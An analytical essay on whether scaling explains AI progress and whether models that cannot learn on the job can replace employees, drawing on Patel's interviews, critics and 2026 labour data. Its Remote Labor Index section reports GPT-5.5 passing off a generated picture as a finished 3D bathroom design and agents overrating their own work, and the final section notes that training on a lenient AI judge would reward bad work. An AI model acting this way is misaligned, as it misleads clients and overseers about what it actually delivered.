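Patel's later experiment with Han helps check whether the book's title is apt. Computation grows fourfold a year, or about 4,000-fold (3.6 orders of magnitude) over the six years in the subtitle. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from newer data and newer designs multiply, their combined effect is a factor of 44 (1.6 orders of magnitude). On these figures, larger runs account for about two-thirds of the improvement in pretraining. The estimate is rough because Patel and Han used very small models and left out reinforcement learning, but it supports the book's emphasis on scaling.

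It is less clear whether the era is over. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever tells Patel that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and that another age of research will follow. Leech was unsure when a reading group asked him in February 2026. In Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, he says that another trillion dollars of scaling would probably still produce improvements, but that nobody is ready to spend it. He also doubts that synthetic data has ended the data shortage, citing the disappointing results of GPT-4.5's very large pretraining run and the labs' continued demand for human-written material.

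Patel had told Limitless that pretraining seemed to be levelling off while reinforcement learning was working. Reinforcement learning also uses more computation as labs expand it, so the disagreement is partly about whether expanding it counts as scaling.

### Why should more computation produce intelligence?

Patel opened his August 2023 interview with Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast by asking why the universe is organised so that applying computation to a wide enough range of data produces something intelligent. Amodei answered that "we still don't know" and called it almost entirely an empirical fact. In the book, passages from Kaplan, Sutskever and Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, immediately follow his answer, and each offers a partial explanation. Patel's question covers both why a model's loss falls so smoothly as it grows and why a model with a lower loss should be able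 to reason.

Kaplan, a physicist by training, addresses the first part. Patel, in *AMA*, an episode recorded for the book's launch, describes Kaplan's answer as a mathematical one about data manifolds. Kaplan had published a theory of this kind with Utkarsh Sharma in 2020. It treats every possible passage of text as a point in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. Real text occupies only a small part of that space, a surface (or manifold) on which passages vary in a much smaller number of independent ways, d. A model with N parameters in effect divides this surface into about N patches and uses a simple approximation within each:

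width of a patch ∝ N^(−1/d)

error within a patch ∝ width²

excess loss ∝ error² ∝ N^(−4/d)

The second line holds when the model fits a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve. The third holds because the loss grows with the square of the error when the error is small. If d is 12, halving the width of every patch requires 2¹², or 4,096, times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss to one-sixteenth.

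The theory therefore predicts a power law and explains why it is so weak, since each improvement takes more parameters when the data can vary in more ways. But the theory is hard to test. The exponent of 0.34 for parameters in the original Chinchilla formula implies a d of about 12, while an earlier estimate of 0.076 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI implies about 53. Deciding between them would require a separate measurement of d, which researchers can only estimate roughly from a model's internal activity. Even a precise value wouldn't answer the second part of the question, because a smooth fall in prediction error doesn't explain why a model can write a proof.

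Sutskever's answer is about that second part. In his Goodreads review of the book, Blazej Banaszewski summarises it as saying that a model has to learn the structure of the world that produced a text to predict it well, so predicting the next word of a book review means simulating the reviewer's thinking. The Believer had made the same argument about *The Selfish Gene*. By 2025 Patel thought events had confirmed it. He told Limitless that a few people had worked out in advance that a model would have to learn science and programming to reach a low enough loss on scientific papers and code, and that this "actually ended up being true".

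The argument is most convincing for a perfect predictor, and no lab has one. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model can lower its average loss considerably by learning more facts and stock phrases while barely improving on the few words where an argument depends on a new idea.

In the *AMA* episode, Patel mentioned a failure that fits this. Don Swanson, a researcher, had noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in ways that resemble a migraine, which suggested a treatment. Models have memorised far more than any person, yet Patel didn't know of one that had made such a connection. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who appears in the book, replied that predicting text gives a model broad knowledge but no practice at research, and that it would need reinforcement learning on similar work. The models that made mathematical discoveries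 in 2026 had been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which supports Douglas's answer.

Shulman looks for biological evidence in the neuron counts that Patel had already used in the appendix to his 2023 essay. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons would weigh about 40 times as much, and a primate brain only about 13 times as much.

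Patel added on Limitless that some birds also have brains that scale well, but a bird with too heavy a brain can't fly. Early humans could meet the energy needs of a bigger brain by finding food more cleverly and by cooking it, so that it took less energy to digest.

Patel doesn't regard this as an explanation. He said that nobody knows why bigger brains made people as intelligent as they are, so the comparison with primates replaces one unexplained effect of scale with another. Biology also doesn't settle how much computation a mind requires. If training a model is like a person learning from birth to 18, Patel put the figure at about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4's training run used 500 times that. If it is more like the whole of evolution, he mentioned estimates of around 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is 20 trillion times Grok 4's run.

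Kaplan's estimate for AGI falls between those figures. According to Arena, he suggests a training run of 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, with a 10 to 30 per cent chance that he is "just kind of nuts". A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use 200 times as much compute as Grok 4's training. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from September 2026, they will reach that size around the beginning of 2030.

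After hearing all these answers, Patel told Limitless, "I don't think we understand." Even so, some insiders have made good forecasts. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, to within a year or two, though he might not have predicted the direction it took with code. This is his own assessment, and it supports the claim that scaling works but doesn't explain why.

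### How much the guests' agreement is worth

The most substantial review, in American Affairs, questions the book's use of oral history, a form that historians developed for people without power. Studs Terkel interviewed steelworkers and Alessandro Portelli interviewed coal miners because official archives had missed something about their lives, whereas many of Patel's subjects run AI companies. The reviewer admires Patel and has long relied on his interviews, but calls the book "a community talking to itself". The book leaves out Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers large language models a dead end, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling. Its main dissenter is François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

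Patel's description of his working methods supports this criticism. In the *AMA* episode he told Douglas and Trenton Bricken, another Anthropic researcher, that the podcast's ideas came from the two of them and a few other people, through a group chat and frequent meetings. Bricken said he benefited just as much from hearing others, and that it was "all regurgitation in one way or another". Both men are guests in the book. When two guests agree that scaling will continue, they may have got the idea from the same conversation, so twenty interviews provide far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

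American Affairs is less convincing when it treats the guests' disagreements as a sign that the book is more than hype. People can disagree about whether AGI is five years or several decades away and still assume that the labs' present work leads there, which is what investors in those labs are betting on. The review also praises the last chapter as an "apples-to-apples comparison" of the guests' dates for AGI, which range from 2025 to 2040. But a footnote to that chapter's title, which Arena quotes, warns that each guest defines AGI differently.

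The missing sceptics are a bigger flaw if the book aims to be comprehensive. Stripe Press, the publisher, advertises "the first comprehensive and contemporary portrait" of the technology, and a book without LeCun or Marcus falls short of that. Leech claims less in a note on Goodreads, where he calls the words "oral history" in the title a "protective amulet" and an admission of modesty. He told the Pathways to Progress group that one purpose of the book was to suggest taking the companies largely at their word when they say they want to build a self-improving system that can solve nearly every other problem. He also said that people shouldn't automatically defer to lab leaders, who have strong incentives and have been wrong before.

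The interviews serve Leech's narrower purpose fairly well, because they record at length what influential people were willing to say publicly in 2023 and 2024 to an interviewer who understood the subject. But the record has gaps. Sebastian Gebski, another Goodreads reviewer, found the guests so careful not to reveal too much that the book became dull. Sorting the passages by subject also makes it harder to follow how one person's views changed.

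Leech quotes a *Wall Street Journal* review that objected to Patel measuring brains in bits and operations per second, units it said "don't apply". If the review is right, the 10²⁴ FLOP figure for a human childhood means little, though the neuron counts would be unaffected. Leech replied sarcastically that the objection would make computational neuroscience "a fake field".

A Goodreads reader, Mindaugas Mozūras, said the book exaggerated in claiming that language models complete 50 per cent of code characters at Google. Google's paper also gave an acceptance rate of 37 per cent, and according to Leech, Mozūras took this to mean that models wrote only about 18 per cent of the code. Leech conceded that Google's sentence was unclear but said that the paper's graph supported the book. He is right, because the graph counts only characters that engineers had accepted.

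In their own commentary, Patel and Leech are more cautious than many of their guests. They write that a language model could in theory perform any task given the right data, but that people who work with one learn to constantly doubt its output. They compare it to "a brilliant but sometimes amnesiac coworker".

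## Why a model that does not learn on the job cannot replace an employee

In June 2025 Patel turned that amnesia into an argument about employment. He was answering people who say that today's AI systems would change the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped. If that were so, large companies would be slow to use AI only because their managers are set in their ways. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel blames the models instead. His argument has five steps:

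1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Users cannot give a language model lasting feedback. They can rewrite its instructions, but its abilities stay as they were when the company released it.
3. Many of the tasks in a job depend on what the worker has learned from doing that job before.
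4. A model can therefore do many of a job's tasks passably and still be unable to hold the job.
5. Until models can learn as employees do, companies will go on needing people, however keen their managers are on AI.

Patel leaves step 3 implicit, but his example relies on it. Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, could rewrite an automatic transcript so it read well. But Patel couldn't teach it his preferences over several months, so he still paid a person to do the work.

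The disagreement had come up shortly before in Patel's interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Douglas expected models to start learning on the job within a year or two and thought the obstacles were more social than technical. Patel replied that nobody at his podcast had vetoed anything and that the models lacked abilities people have. Bricken wondered whether Patel was giving them enough context and the right tools. Douglas suspected the models would become "incredible" at the work if someone built a reinforcement learning loop for the podcast, but he granted that users had no way to set one up.

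Douglas explained that such a loop is also hard to design. He sometimes closes a suggestion from Claude even though the code is 90 per cent right, then copies out the version he wanted. A system that counted this as a rejection would train the model to avoid nearly correct work.

### Evidence from producing a podcast

Patel spent a hundred or so hours trying to build small tools for his production work. He asked models to rewrite transcripts for readability, find clips worth posting on Twitter, and sometimes write essays with him. These tasks are short and self-contained, and both the input and the output are text. He reasoned that they should suit a language model better than most office work, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them.

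That rating shows that the tools disappointed Patel, but not that they did so because they don't learn. A new employee might also start at 5. The argument depends on how much the model and the employee have each improved six months later, and Patel gives no scores over time for the models or his staff. He says only that his editors have become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience likes.

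Patel's essay-writing sessions are better evidence. One rewritten paragraph was enough to improve the model's next suggestions, so the model must already have been able to write something closer to what he wanted, and had only lacked the information about what that was. This supports Patel's claim that context makes a worker useful. It also suggests a remedy, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, proposed that month in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He called the problem a "Skill Issue", slang for a failure caused by the user's lack of skill rather than by the tool. He argued that if a few paragraphs are enough to convey Patel's style, Patel could collect some good examples and load them at the start of every session.

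Mowshowitz had a similar answer to the complaint that Claude Code undoes earlier improvements. He said programmers leave comments in their code to explain why a line should stay as it is, and Claude would see those comments whenever it went to change the code. He thought this should work but hadn't tested it.

Patel's experience at one small company shows that reluctant managers are not the whole explanation, because he likes the technology and needed nobody's permission to use it, but it can't show how common his difficulty is. Matt Reardon, one of the people Mowshowitz quotes, accused Patel of assuming that the work he knows best is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz thought Patel's work was harder, since Patel does things most people can't, but he thought most hours of white-collar work were far less bespoke. Another respondent, Herbie Bradley, defended Patel, saying that most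 researchers he knew considered continual learning a big problem to solve before AGI.

Trials like Patel's can still reveal things that benchmarks miss. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a researcher's trial of agents on three tasks from his own workplace. He argued for more such experiments, partly because benchmarks kept running into the same bottlenecks. Testing Patel's argument would require scoring a model and a new employee on the same work in their first week and again after six months.

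By September 2026, an agent had taken over part of the podcast's production. In a sponsor message for Grok Bot, Patel says his team uses it "as a producer". A human editor still cuts the interview, but when he posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the relevant moments. An advertisement is weak evidence of how well this works.

### The saxophone lesson

To show why written instructions fall short, Patel compares two ways of teaching the saxophone. Normally, a child blows into the instrument, listens to the sound, adjusts and tries again. In the other method, a student gets a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. A second student reads the notes and tries to play the music of the jazz saxophonist Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails, the teacher improves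 the notes for a third. Patel says no child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

Each student stands for a new session with a model, and the notes stand for the prompt. The teacher learns from every failure, but no student makes a second attempt. The notes also leave out much of what the teacher knows, because nobody can fully put into words how playing depends on breath and fingers.

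The comparison is partly unfair to language models, because they are not beginners. A model is more like an experienced session musician who joins a band for one evening and reads a page about how it plays its songs. The page may be enough, since the musician already knows how to play and only needs to learn the band's habits. Written work is also easier to convey than music, because a user can put a finished example of what he wants into the prompt, while a music teacher can't put a sound into written instructions.

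Mowshowitz doubts that even the saxophone lesson would fail. He says the notes could run to millions of tokens, with access to far more when needed, and the teacher could write programs to handle parts of the task. The teacher could also send in exactly the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary. This is a real advantage because the teacher can test a change to the notes over many attempts without differences between students affecting the results.

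He adds that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. That wouldn't show that anyone can learn the instrument from written instructions, but an employer who only wants the music might not care.

### Jobs that someone could hand over in writing

The more a job resembles Patel's saxophone example, the worse the work would get if a competent stranger took over with only the files. In software the loss is often modest, because the code, tests and comments record much of what a newcomer needs. Patel himself makes an exception for software because he considers it "very text-based". The loss would be much greater if the stranger replaced a salesperson who has dealt with the same client for ten years, or a manager who knows which two colleagues can't work together. Nobody has written down what these employees know, partly because some of it would be awkward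 to put in writing.

Patel's own tasks differ in how easily he could teach them to a model. A style guide and a dozen before-and-after examples would probably convey most of what he wants from a transcript. Choosing clips is more like learning the saxophone, since a good choice depends on a feeling for what the audience has responded to. Essay writing falls in between, because he could show the model what he wanted even when he couldn't describe it.

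But people need more instruction than this comparison implies. Bricken said in the interview that most people who had to edit a photo in Photoshop for the first time would look for a video of someone else doing it and copy what they saw. Mowshowitz points out that many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that hospitals run at a loss.

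Mowshowitz argues that few companies have invested anything comparable in training a model for one role. Patel's hundred hours come to about two and a half working weeks, while an editor works roughly a thousand hours in the six months Patel allows for learning the job. But Patel spent the hundred hours himself, whereas an editor spends most of the thousand hours working and learns from that work without Patel having to design the lessons. The comparison therefore shows that Patel could have tried much harder, but it doesn't resolve his complaint that models don't learn on the job as an editor does.

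### Would a quarter of white-collar jobs disappear?

Patel thought in the essay that if AI progress stopped completely in June 2025, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He was responding to Bricken, who had told him in an interview to expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Bricken thought the tasks were so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that it would be worth spoon-feeding each one to a model.

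Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient if given enough of the right data, which would cost very little to collect compared with the salaries for all that work. He imagined pretraining a model on "every screen in America" and then rewarding it for results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and people like it. He said the labs were not yet doing this and were spending much more on computation than on human-made data.

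The two sides mean different things by a stall. Douglas means that the labs stop inventing new algorithms but continue to collect data and train models. Patel's wording suggests that everything stops, but he adds that more data would leave white-collar work in much the same position unless continual learning also improved. They therefore disagree about more than the definition. If Douglas is right, the labs can teach the model each job in advance, so it doesn't have to learn at work.

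Bricken was also talking about tasks, while Patel was talking about employment. Suppose ten people each do ten equal tasks, and a model takes over three from each person. The remaining seventy tasks are enough work for seven people, so the firm could cut 30 per cent of its staff even though the model doesn't do all of anyone's job. So Patel's reason for thinking that models can't be employees doesn't by itself show that employment would fall by less than a quarter.

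Patel needs a further assumption, which he can draw from his view of context. If each of the remaining tasks depends on knowledge that only one worker has, seven people can't do the work of ten. Cheaper work might also bring in more orders and keep all ten busy. Neither effect is certain to be large enough, so the 25 per cent figure is best read as his guess.

Nobody can test the claim directly, because AI progress didn't stop. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. By comparison, a quarter of American white-collar employment would be more than 15 million jobs. The count leaves out firms that give another reason for layoffs or stop hiring. Companies also need time to reorganise, so a small number of cuts in 2026 doesn't show how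 many jobs the models of 2025 could have replaced by 2030.

Mowshowitz expects much of the effect to come from that reorganisation. He thinks models stuck at the 2025 level would still transform the economy, because people would build new ways of working around what the models can do instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit into "existing human-shaped holes". One of his readers, a software engineer, made a related point against Patel's account of large companies. The engineer argued that many ordinary businesses still can't use a spreadsheet to work out when their warehouse will run short of parts, so their failure to use AI may be weak evidence about what AI can do.

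### Is learning what the models lack?

Ryan Greenblatt also doubted that models would replace most white-collar workers without further progress, but he disagreed with Patel about the reason. In a comment on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that most useful tasks are limited by something other than learning on the job. In software engineering, for example, the models of mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, which is too little time to gain much experience of a job. Greenblatt thought the models usually failed because they were poor at acting on their own or were confused.

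He granted that an inability to learn might limit models on Patel's podcasting tasks. But he thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired work) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the problem, and that no company had yet offered this as an easy-to-use feature.

Progress in programming has since largely fit Greenblatt's explanation. Agents advanced to day-long tasks because the labs trained better models, though those models still didn't learn on the job. But Patel expected written summaries to work best in software, so this progress doesn't show that other jobs will follow.

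The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says that the developers excluded projects that involve direct client contact or need long-term evaluation.

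These exclusions make the index a poor test of whether an agent can hold a job, but it is still useful for testing Greenblatt's claim. The freelancer worked from a written brief, so a lack of accumulated knowledge about the client can't explain why an agent fails. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began and on 15.8 per cent in July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead. The Center judged, for example, that Fable 5's 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company was not good enough for a client to accept.

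Scale Labs also found that 45.6 per cent of the first agents' failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete. Others had corrupt files or inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. An agent could make any of these mistakes on its first day, and better memory of previous clients would do little to prevent them. But the freelancers had years of practice in their trades, which Patel would also count as learning on the job.

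For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $30 for the original agents, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and send it back for revision. The critic improved the results, which supports Mowshowitz's view that people can get more out of existing models. Because the models and the tools both changed after the first results, it is unclear from the published figures how much each contributed.

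A critic was necessary because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the human judges passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to discover this.

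This weakness connects Greenblatt's explanation with Patel's. Patel's ideal employee learns by examining failures, but a model can't learn this way from a failure it mistakes for a success. If such a model could update itself permanently, it might learn the wrong lesson, as in Douglas's example of the code he closed. Better judgement would help a model with a single project and also make learning on the job more feasible.

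In his November 2026 replies to readers, Patel still said that models can do less at work because they can't learn on the job, although he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He called it naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude it could automate all white-collar work. But he also said current systems are worse than people at almost everything, which is closer to Greenblatt's position. In 2025, by contrast, he had allowed that a model's starting level at many tasks might be higher than the average person's.

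### Hiring in 2026

Employers' hiring also gives some indication of how much of a job agents can take over. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, examined 34.8 million American job postings by public companies. He measured each company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly use of agents across more than 400 models. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower over nine.

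These figures compare companies and don't show how many jobs were lost across the economy. The exposure measure also depends partly on what investors believe about AI. Tsyvinski checked it against companies' own statements about using AI, and found a larger difference, 4.73 per cent over six months, after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0.

Recent changes in freelance work fit Mowshowitz's prediction of new working arrangements. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting, that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies profit when people use AI in such projects, but the result is at least a reminder that automating some tasks can create demand for others.

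The decline Tsyvinski found was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant effect on senior ones. We would expect this if Patel is right, since senior staff have more of the experience that a model can't acquire. But the same pattern could arise if junior staff do more of the coding and routine writing that agents already do well, and job postings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

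## Can longer context, notes or retraining do the same work?

An employer can teach an existing model about its business by giving it more text to read, having it write notes for later sessions, or paying for further training. Patel has argued against each of these as a replacement for learning on the job, while several of his critics think some mixture of them will be enough.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
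|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The whole session, word for word | Everything, once the session ends | Computation and memory, which grow with the length of the text |
| Session summary | The main points | Whatever the summary leaves out, often the reasons | Very little |
| Memory files | Notes and documents of any length | Anything the model didn't write down or can't find | Space in the window and time spent reading |
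| Fine-tuning | Facts and habits, in the weights | Some of the model's earlier skills | Preparing data, and repeating the work for each new model |
| Reinforcement learning on feedback | Behaviour that scored well | Good behaviour that the grader misses | Many graded attempts |
| Weight updates during use | Lasting skills, if the method works | Earlier skills, if the updates damage them | Research, since nobody has shown it working for whole jobs |

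### Never ending the session

An AI editor could in principle keep six months of drafts, corrections and conversations in its context window and consult them for every new episode. Context windows are now long enough to make this worth considering. According to Nathan Lambert's AI research newsletter, *Interconnects*, Claude and Gemini could take in a million tokens or more in August 2025, and GPT-5 could take in 400,000.

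Patel objects to the cost. In a July 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning, not raw intelligence, is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), he argued that a jump from 2 million tokens to a billion was implausible because the cost of attention grows quadratically. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons for a text of n tokens is:

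1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n²/2

The model makes about 2 × 10¹² comparisons for 2 million tokens and 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion, which is 250,000 times as many for a text 500 times longer.

A video editor could need a billion tokens. Gemini converts each second of video into about 300 tokens, so a thousand hours of footage, roughly six months of full-time work, comes to 1.08 billion. Language takes far fewer tokens. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads 200 million tokens before adulthood, or about 5.6 million every six months. That is less than three times the 2-million-token window and would take about eight times as many comparisons between tokens. His objection is therefore much stronger for an editor who watches footage than for an office worker who deals mostly in words.

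Memory is a further cost. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the software stores a set of numbers for each earlier token at every layer of the network. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that this store grows in proportion to the text and soon takes up more memory than the model itself. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, for example, each token would take up:

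80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The model's weights occupy 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the store would exceed that size at about 427,000 tokens. Newer designs reduce both requirements by using more efficient kinds of attention in some layers. Baseten, which sells services for running models, concludes that systems that learn continuously will have to move information into the weights.

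### Notes for the next session

A summary is an alternative that takes little compute. Patel says Claude Code compresses its session into one about every half hour, and he complains that it then undid an optimisation. For example, some odd-looking code might make a program run faster, and the summary might record that the code is finished but not why it looks odd. In the next session the model would see untidy code, tidy it, and make the program slow again. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later, and the reason for a decision seems unimportant until somebody wants to reverse it.

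*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more careful version. When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short "memories", such as the language a company prefers for its emails, and separate documentation of everything it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window permanently, while the documentation is stored on disk for the model to consult when needed.

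The post uses invented numbers to show how long this could last. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, that takes 500 days. By then the company will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them and continue.

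Many products already work roughly like this, though not very well. To write a useful note, a model has to identify which of its current information a fresh copy would lack, and early memory features often saved things that didn't matter. Models also misuse good notes. The post describes the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 bringing up a remembered fact about apples in conversations where it was irrelevant.

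The post's proposed remedy, offered as an untested sketch, is to train models to take notes. A model would do a task and write notes, and then a fresh copy would attempt another task with those notes. Training would reward the combined result and penalise long notes. Of the later tasks, 89 per cent would be similar to the first, 1 per cent would be identical, and 10 per cent would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes.

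Lambert is more confident. In his August 2025 reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he calls the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks hardly anyone has given a model all the relevant context of their job in a form it can read. Everything he had published in *Interconnects* came to about 500,000 tokens, by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, and would fit into an existing model's context window. If each post were also labelled with its subject and readership figures, he would expect the model to give good advice on presenting his work. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

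Lambert also objects to using people as the standard. Engineers didn't improve the Wright brothers' aeroplane by making it more like a bird, and in his view language model systems will learn continually without learning as people do. That is a fair point about method, but Patel's test is whether the editor is better after six months, however it learns. Lambert admitted that he had never tried loading his archive into a model. An archive of finished posts also leaves out the drafts he rejected and why he rejected them, which is much of what a new editor would want to know.

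Patel had not changed his mind by August 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that AIs couldn't do whole jobs as competently as people if they had to "just write Markdown files from session to session" (Markdown is a simple format for text files). He returned to the saxophone students, this time imagining an unlimited number of them, each reading all the notes left by earlier students. He still thought none would play well on the first try.

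Better search of a large store of text would make notes more useful, but it would not answer that objection. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context window and let the model search it with short programs or pass pieces of it to copies of itself. With GPT-5, the method gave much better results on long texts at about the same median cost, but took several times as long.

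### Could a model learn a new subject from its context?

Notes help a model only if it can understand them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model with fixed weights could not understand notes on a truly new subject. He thinks people confuse losing track of information with failing to build new knowledge. A database helps with lost information, but he says no collection of notes would turn a 15-year-old into the expert she could be at 35, and no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

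Byrnes illustrates the argument in his title with a program that teaches itself the Atari game Breakout. It starts by playing at random and improves by changing its weights over millions of steps. Researchers could train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The transformer may be able to copy both the beginner and the expert. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving beyond the play it had seen, because its temporary calculations would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to build a new field.

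Byrnes illustrates the limit with an experiment that nobody has run, in which researchers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information cannot flow back from a later layer to an earlier one. A reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A model with none of this in its weights would have to work through the whole sequence in a single pass, and start again for the next token. A student, by contrast, learns as she reads, and after a few weeks she understands sentences that once baffled her.

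One reader replied that a reasoning model can write down what it works out. Those words go back in at the first layer, so each pass can build on a good explanation from an earlier pass, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this but thought further scaling would plausibly improve them.

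Another reader reported a small experiment on the claim about imitation. He trained an LSTM, a network that carries a running state from one step to the next, to copy a rule for finding the best of several slot machines by trial and error. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to step 100. A network can therefore pick up a simple learning rule by imitation, though 100 steps is far fewer than millions.

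Some of Byrnes's other evidence quickly became outdated. He cited mathematicians who agreed that language models had not been coming up with useful new concepts. Models' mathematical discoveries in 2026 suggest that a model can get further with fixed weights than his examples implied, although a proof doesn't show how many new concepts the model needed to find it.

Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, podcast editing is different because the model's training already covers jokes, cuts and audiences, and it only has to learn one host's taste. Patel's experience with the rewritten paragraph shows that a model can learn some of that taste within a session. Byrnes's argument applies better to a scientist who spends ten years developing a new theory.

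### Putting the lesson into the weights

What a model learns through fine-tuning lasts after the session ends. A law firm could take a general model and train it first on legal work, then on one country's law and the firm's own files.

Most customers who do this use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's large tables of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 262,144, or 256 times fewer. A firm can remove the addition, BA, at any time and get the original model back. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers adjust Gemini this way and that each addition needs only as much memory as a short phone video. Because the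 addition is so small, it can adjust a model's style or add a modest body of facts, but it is poorly suited to teaching a large new skill.

Changing all the weights gives the model more room to learn, but risks catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. It has learned weights of 1 and 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. Now it has to learn that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on that example raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because the second input is 0. The model now gets the new example right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1.

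Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both answers, but only training on both examples together would have found them. Labs therefore mix older material into later training, which is much cheaper than starting again. A customer can't easily do the same, because the lab doesn't share its training data and nobody has a list of all the abilities that might suffer.

Brains seem to avoid the problem by learning at two speeds. As *Transformer* explains, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes gradually. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus to feed lasting changes into the rest of the network.

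In June 2025, Patel made a different objection to fine-tuning, which was that somebody has to decide what to train on. He wrote that his editors would not have become so good if he had needed to build a separate reinforcement learning exercise for each part of their work. There is also too little feedback. A host who comments on one episode a week produces 26 sets of comments in six months, whereas a lab's training run may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task.

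Patel imagined a way around this, in which a smarter model could take a general comment, invent practice problems with checkable answers, and train on them until it acquired the skill. From the outside, this might look like an employee going away and improving. He thought it sounded "really hard" and didn't know whether it would work for many kinds of feedback.

### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning need not be as artificial as Patel made it sound. He said a model could train on the job itself instead of on invented exercises, using its own and its colleagues' assessments of its work. This follows from his view that models are worse than people at judging their own work and learning from each attempt, but only by degree.

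The judge has to be robust, because training will exploit any weakness in it. In the Center for AI Safety's trial, the AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as the human judges did, so they rejected at least 65 per cent of the work it approved. A model trained on those verdicts would mostly reward itself for bad work.

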